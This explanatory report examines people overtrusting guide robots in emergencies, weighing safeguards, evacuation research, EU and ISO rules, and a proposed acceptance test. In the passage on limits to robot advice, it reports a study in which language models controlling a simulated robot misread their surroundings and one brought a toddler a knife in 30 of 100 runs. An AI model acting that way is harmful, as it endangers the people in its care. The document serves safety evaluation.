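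The delivery-robot study gives this idea some indirect support. After reading the robot's question, helpers commonly examined the puddle and the path before answering, and four tried to clear the way. A specific question seems to have made them look at the ground as well as the robot. But they were in no hurry, and nobody has shown that people would do the same during an alarm.

An imperfect check can still make people safer. Suppose a robot's exit is safe 90% of the time and a visitor's usual exit is safe 80% of the time, independently of the robot's. A check exposes 80% of the robot's errors but also leads the visitor to reject 5% of its correct directions. A visitor who takes the usual exit whenever the robot's directions fail the check reaches safety 95.5% of the time, compared with 90% for one who always follows the robot.

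Asking people to check a robot's guidance helps only if they actually look and the check relates to the likely error. A robot with an old floor plan might ask whether the visitor can see the sign for stairwell B. The sign could be there even if builders had locked the stairwell, so the visitor would become more confident for no good reason. Checks also take time, and some are dangerous, such as walking towards a smoky door to inspect it.

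### A less human body or manner

A less human-like robot might mislead fewer people, since more people followed the humanoid in the virtual fires and shootings. Holbrook recommends, according to UC Merced, that designers avoid making robots too human-like in some contexts, because faces, voices and gestures that help people connect with a robot may also increase risk. Aroyo and colleagues argue that designers are responsible for the human qualities people wrongly attribute to their robots, and that deception can result from negligence as well as intent.

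A plainer body would not be enough by itself, since almost half of the participants followed the plainer robot into danger. It might also make people less likely to follow a robot that is right, which the study did not measure. Suppose it lowers following by 20 percentage points in every situation, and the usual exit is safe with probability 0.95. When the robot works normally and is right with probability 0.98, the plainer body means that six fewer people in every thousand reach safety. When a fault has reduced the robot's reliability to 0.70, 50 more people in every thousand reach safety. With these numbers, the plainer body helps more people reach safety overall only if the robot is faulty in more than about 11% of emergencies.

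Ayaz and colleagues saw that people were wary of an expressive humanoid that made errors, and people might be less wary if the robot had no expressions. In the drone experiments, a humanoid body didn't add to the robot's influence. Designers therefore can't assume that replacing a face with a box will make people more careful in every task.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends matching a robot's appearance and manner to its actual role and abilities. This is better than making every robot look mechanical, but it is hard to apply to a general-purpose humanoid, which may be good at carrying boxes but bad at judging whether a staircase is safe.

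### Limits on what the robot may advise

A maker could stop a robot from giving advice that it has no way to check. For example, a home humanoid without a gas sensor would be allowed to tell its owner to leave when they report a smell of gas, but never to say that the smell is harmless.

The rule should not depend only on the language model obeying it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the Claude models nearly always behaved well in written versions of their six situations. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. A limit that works in text may therefore fail in a robot. A separate program that blocks forbidden statements would be more dependable, although it would also need testing.

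Simple limits on what a robot may say can be wrong in unusual emergencies. A robot allowed to tell people to leave but never to stay would not delay people in a fire, but it could send them towards a gunman when they should hide. People might also assume that the maker has checked everything a robot is allowed to say, though no study seems to have tested this.

### Stopping and switching off

Everyone in the shutdown group in the virtual emergencies fled or hid, which is the most promising result for any of the safeguards. But this safeguard requires the robot to detect its own fault, and an outdated floor plan or a camera image misread with high confidence may produce no error message.

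A disabled robot also has to stop giving any directions. In the broken and immobilized conditions of the 2016 corridor experiment, nearly everyone still went where the robot pointed. A disabled robot should therefore lower its arms, turn off its "emergency guide" lights and announce that it cannot help.

Humanoids are harder to stop safely, because cutting the power to a standing robot can make it fall. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. This response is unrelated to guidance, but a similar posture could show that a robot had stopped guiding people. Even a safely stopped robot might block a narrow corridor, and a visitor who had relied on it might not remember the way out.

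### Drills in which the robot is sometimes wrong

People could practise refusing a robot's instructions before they need to. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* proposes structured first sessions in which users experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. In a workplace drill, for example, the robot could point to a door that staff had visibly blocked, and workers would have to find another exit.

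Judging by the virtual emergencies, watching a robot make a mistake is probably not enough to keep people from following it. In a drill, people also have to act on the error and then learn whether they were right. Jones and colleagues' participants learned to discount a bad adviser from this kind of feedback. The lesson may need repeating, since the faulty demonstration in the cat-feeding story soon lost its influence.

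Drills in which a robot is wrong too often could teach people to ignore it. Suppose a robot is right 98% of the time and the usual exit is safe 95% of the time. A new employee with no prior opinion who sees the robot make one staged error in four drills might reasonably estimate its reliability at four in six, or 67%, and refuse to follow it in a real fire. Telling people afterwards that the error was staged, and which sign gave it away, should reduce this problem. Nobody seems to have tested this with guide robots.

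### Whether robots should lead evacuations at all

All of these safeguards would matter less if robots did not guide people in the first place. Researchers disagree about whether they should.

*Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023) describes emergencies in which ordinary guidance fails. An earthquake can make a building's map useless, and a fire may force people to use a distant or improvised exit. Some people freeze, stay where they are or follow information that is obviously wrong. A fixed exit sign cannot respond to any of this and still points to a staircase that has filled with smoke.

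Guide robots are easiest to justify when they have information that the people inside lack. Suppose smoke has cut the probability that the usual exit is safe to 0.80, and a robot connected to the detectors indicates a safe exit with probability 0.97. For every thousand people who follow the robot instead of using the usual exit, 170 more reach safety on average. A robot could also direct some people away from an overcrowded door.

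Supporters of guide robots acknowledge overtrust. Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, says that people tend to rely on robots when they should not, but often need to trust a robot before they will use it correctly. Nayyar and Wagner conclude that researchers have an ethical duty to evaluate evacuation robots thoroughly before anyone deploys them.

By contrast, Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026) argue in *Beyond Collision Avoidance* that legal liability and the complexities of trust largely rule robots out as authoritative guides. They cite the 2016 corridor study as evidence of overtrust and recommend that robots already in a building yield and keep clear. This policy is cautious, since a robot that gives no directions cannot send anybody to a locked door. It also suits the many delivery and cleaning robots that have no information about a fire but could still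 obstruct people escaping from it.

Zhou and colleagues compared four ways for such robots to behave. In a game, 56 people escaped from a virtual hotel through a corridor 2.2 metres wide that contained four robots. The corridor had niches big enough for a robot for half of the participants and plain walls for the rest. Everyone experienced all four behaviours and ranked them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

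| What the robots did | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Pulled aside, into niches where there were any | 1.29 |
| Moved along the edge of the corridor towards the exit | 2.25 |
| Stopped where they were | 2.91 |
| Took the shortest path down the middle | 3.55 |

People's closest distance to a robot averaged 1.66 metres when the robots used the niches, compared with 0.81 metres in the plain corridor. The low rank for stopping matters because the researchers describe stopping as the industry's usual response to a crowd, and a simple shutdown would also make the robot stop.

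The experiment supports pulling aside over the other three behaviours, but it did not compare keeping clear with guiding. Each participant was alone, most measures recorded participants' opinions, and the researchers acknowledge that people might react differently in a real emergency or a crowd. They assert that there is a liability problem without analysing any particular law. In 2021, Aroyo and colleagues listed the division of liability as a topic for research.

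Much of the dispute depends on what information the robot has. A robot with no connection to the building's alarms can do little to help an evacuee and should get out of the way. If a robot has live information about smoke and blocked exits, staying silent is also risky, because people may walk into a danger it had detected. The case for letting such a robot guide people is reasonable, but it depends on evidence that they will stop following it when its information is wrong.

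### What the rules require

Several laws and standards apply to robots or to the AI inside them. The ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems | Adopted, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU, including many robots | Adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 |
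| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, with a revision for service robots more generally | 2014 edition published; the revision was still a draft in 2025 |
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | New editions published in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, such as those with legs | Under development in 2025, with no sign of publication since |

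Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to addressing overtrust. It requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. It also names automation bias as a tendency those people should remain aware of. The article could help a security guard monitoring a robot from a control room, but it would not directly help a visitor following the robot down a corridor, because the visitor is not assigned to oversee it.

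The article may not apply to a guide robot. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The list covers AI that sorts emergency calls or dispatches fire crews, but it does not mention guiding people out of buildings. AI in certain regulated products also counts as high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment. The 2024 text included machinery among those products, but makers would need to check how the amended Act treats it.

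EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU Council gave the amendments final approval in June. According to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), they delay the duties for the eight listed areas by 16 months but leave the human oversight requirements unchanged. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendments mainly bought time.

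A duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system already applies, and Mills dates it to 2 August 2026. Disclosure is unlikely to reduce overtrust in robots, because people in the evacuation experiments could see that their guide was a machine and followed it anyway.

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. Where relevant, it also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to tell operators what they are going to do and why. That should make a robot's movements less surprising. But an explanation can make a wrong instruction more persuasive, so a robot that meets this requirement could still lead more people to follow it when it is wrong.

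The ISO standards deal mostly with physical hazards, such as a robot striking someone or falling over. But the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 also treats a robot's incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard, and these could include choosing a bad route. Sárosi found that key safety standards for humanoids lagged behind the technology.

None of these laws or standards appears to require makers to test how people respond to a wrong instruction, so a robot could meet all the rules that apply to it without anyone knowing whether people would follow it to a locked door.

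### A sample acceptance test

A building owner could require such a test before putting a guide robot into service. The design below adapts Nayyar and Wagner's procedure, in which a robot leads people to a cubicle to read an article and a smoke alarm sounds without warning.

1. Researchers load an outdated floor plan into the robot that shows a storeroom as an exit. The robot controls itself, so any safeguard it has can operate.
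2. The robot takes each participant into a wrong room on the way to the reading task. The participant then reads the article, receives payment and hears that the study is over.
3. The alarm sounds. From the corridor, the participant can see a dark doorway blocked by furniture and, in the other direction, a marked exit with daylight behind it.
4. Unless a safeguard stops it, the robot directs the participant to the dark doorway.

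Staff wait out of sight near both doors. Anyone who goes to the dark doorway, or is still standing beside the robot after a minute, counts as having followed it.

The researchers randomly assign people to this group or one of two others. In the no-robot group, a staff member leads participants to the cubicle and leaves before the alarm. This shows whether people can find the better exit by themselves. In the working-robot group, the robot has the correct plan and directs people to a clear but unfamiliar exit. Without the working-robot group, a robot could pass the test because people never follow it, even when it is right.

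The robot's owner must decide what share of people can acceptably follow it when it is faulty. Suppose the robot has a serious fault in 2% of emergencies, half of the people who follow it then are harmed, and the owner will accept at most one such injury per thousand evacuees. Since 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.001, the owner's limit is met only if at most 10% of people follow the faulty robot.

If nobody in a test of 29 people followed the robot when it was wrong, that would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of people would follow it, because a robot that 10% of people follow would produce that result less than 5% of the time. But this test would be too strict on good robots. Because a single follower means failure, a robot that only 3% of people follow would fail 59% of the time. If the test used 76 people and allowed up to three followers, a robot that 10% of people follow would still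 pass less than 5% of the time, but one that 3% follow would pass 81% of the time.

| Group | Result needed from 76 people |
|---|---|
| Faulty robot | At most 3 follow it |
| No robot | At most 3 go to the dark doorway |
| Working robot | At least 67 follow it |

Meeting the last requirement would show with 95% confidence that more than 80% of people follow the robot when it is right. If too many people in the no-robot group choose the dark doorway, the better exit was not obvious enough, and the researchers should change the setting and start again.

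The whole test needs 228 people who come out into the corridor, more than five times as many as took part in the 2016 experiment. The robots in the virtual fires and shootings, which 59% of people followed, would almost certainly have failed the test.

A robot that will work in a building for years needs more than one test. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends measuring people's behaviour rather than their attitudes, and doing so over repeated encounters. The owner could repeat the test with new participants who have used the robot without problems for a month, and again after any major software update. A care home would also need results from older people, because residents might keep following a mistaken robot that students would readily abandon.
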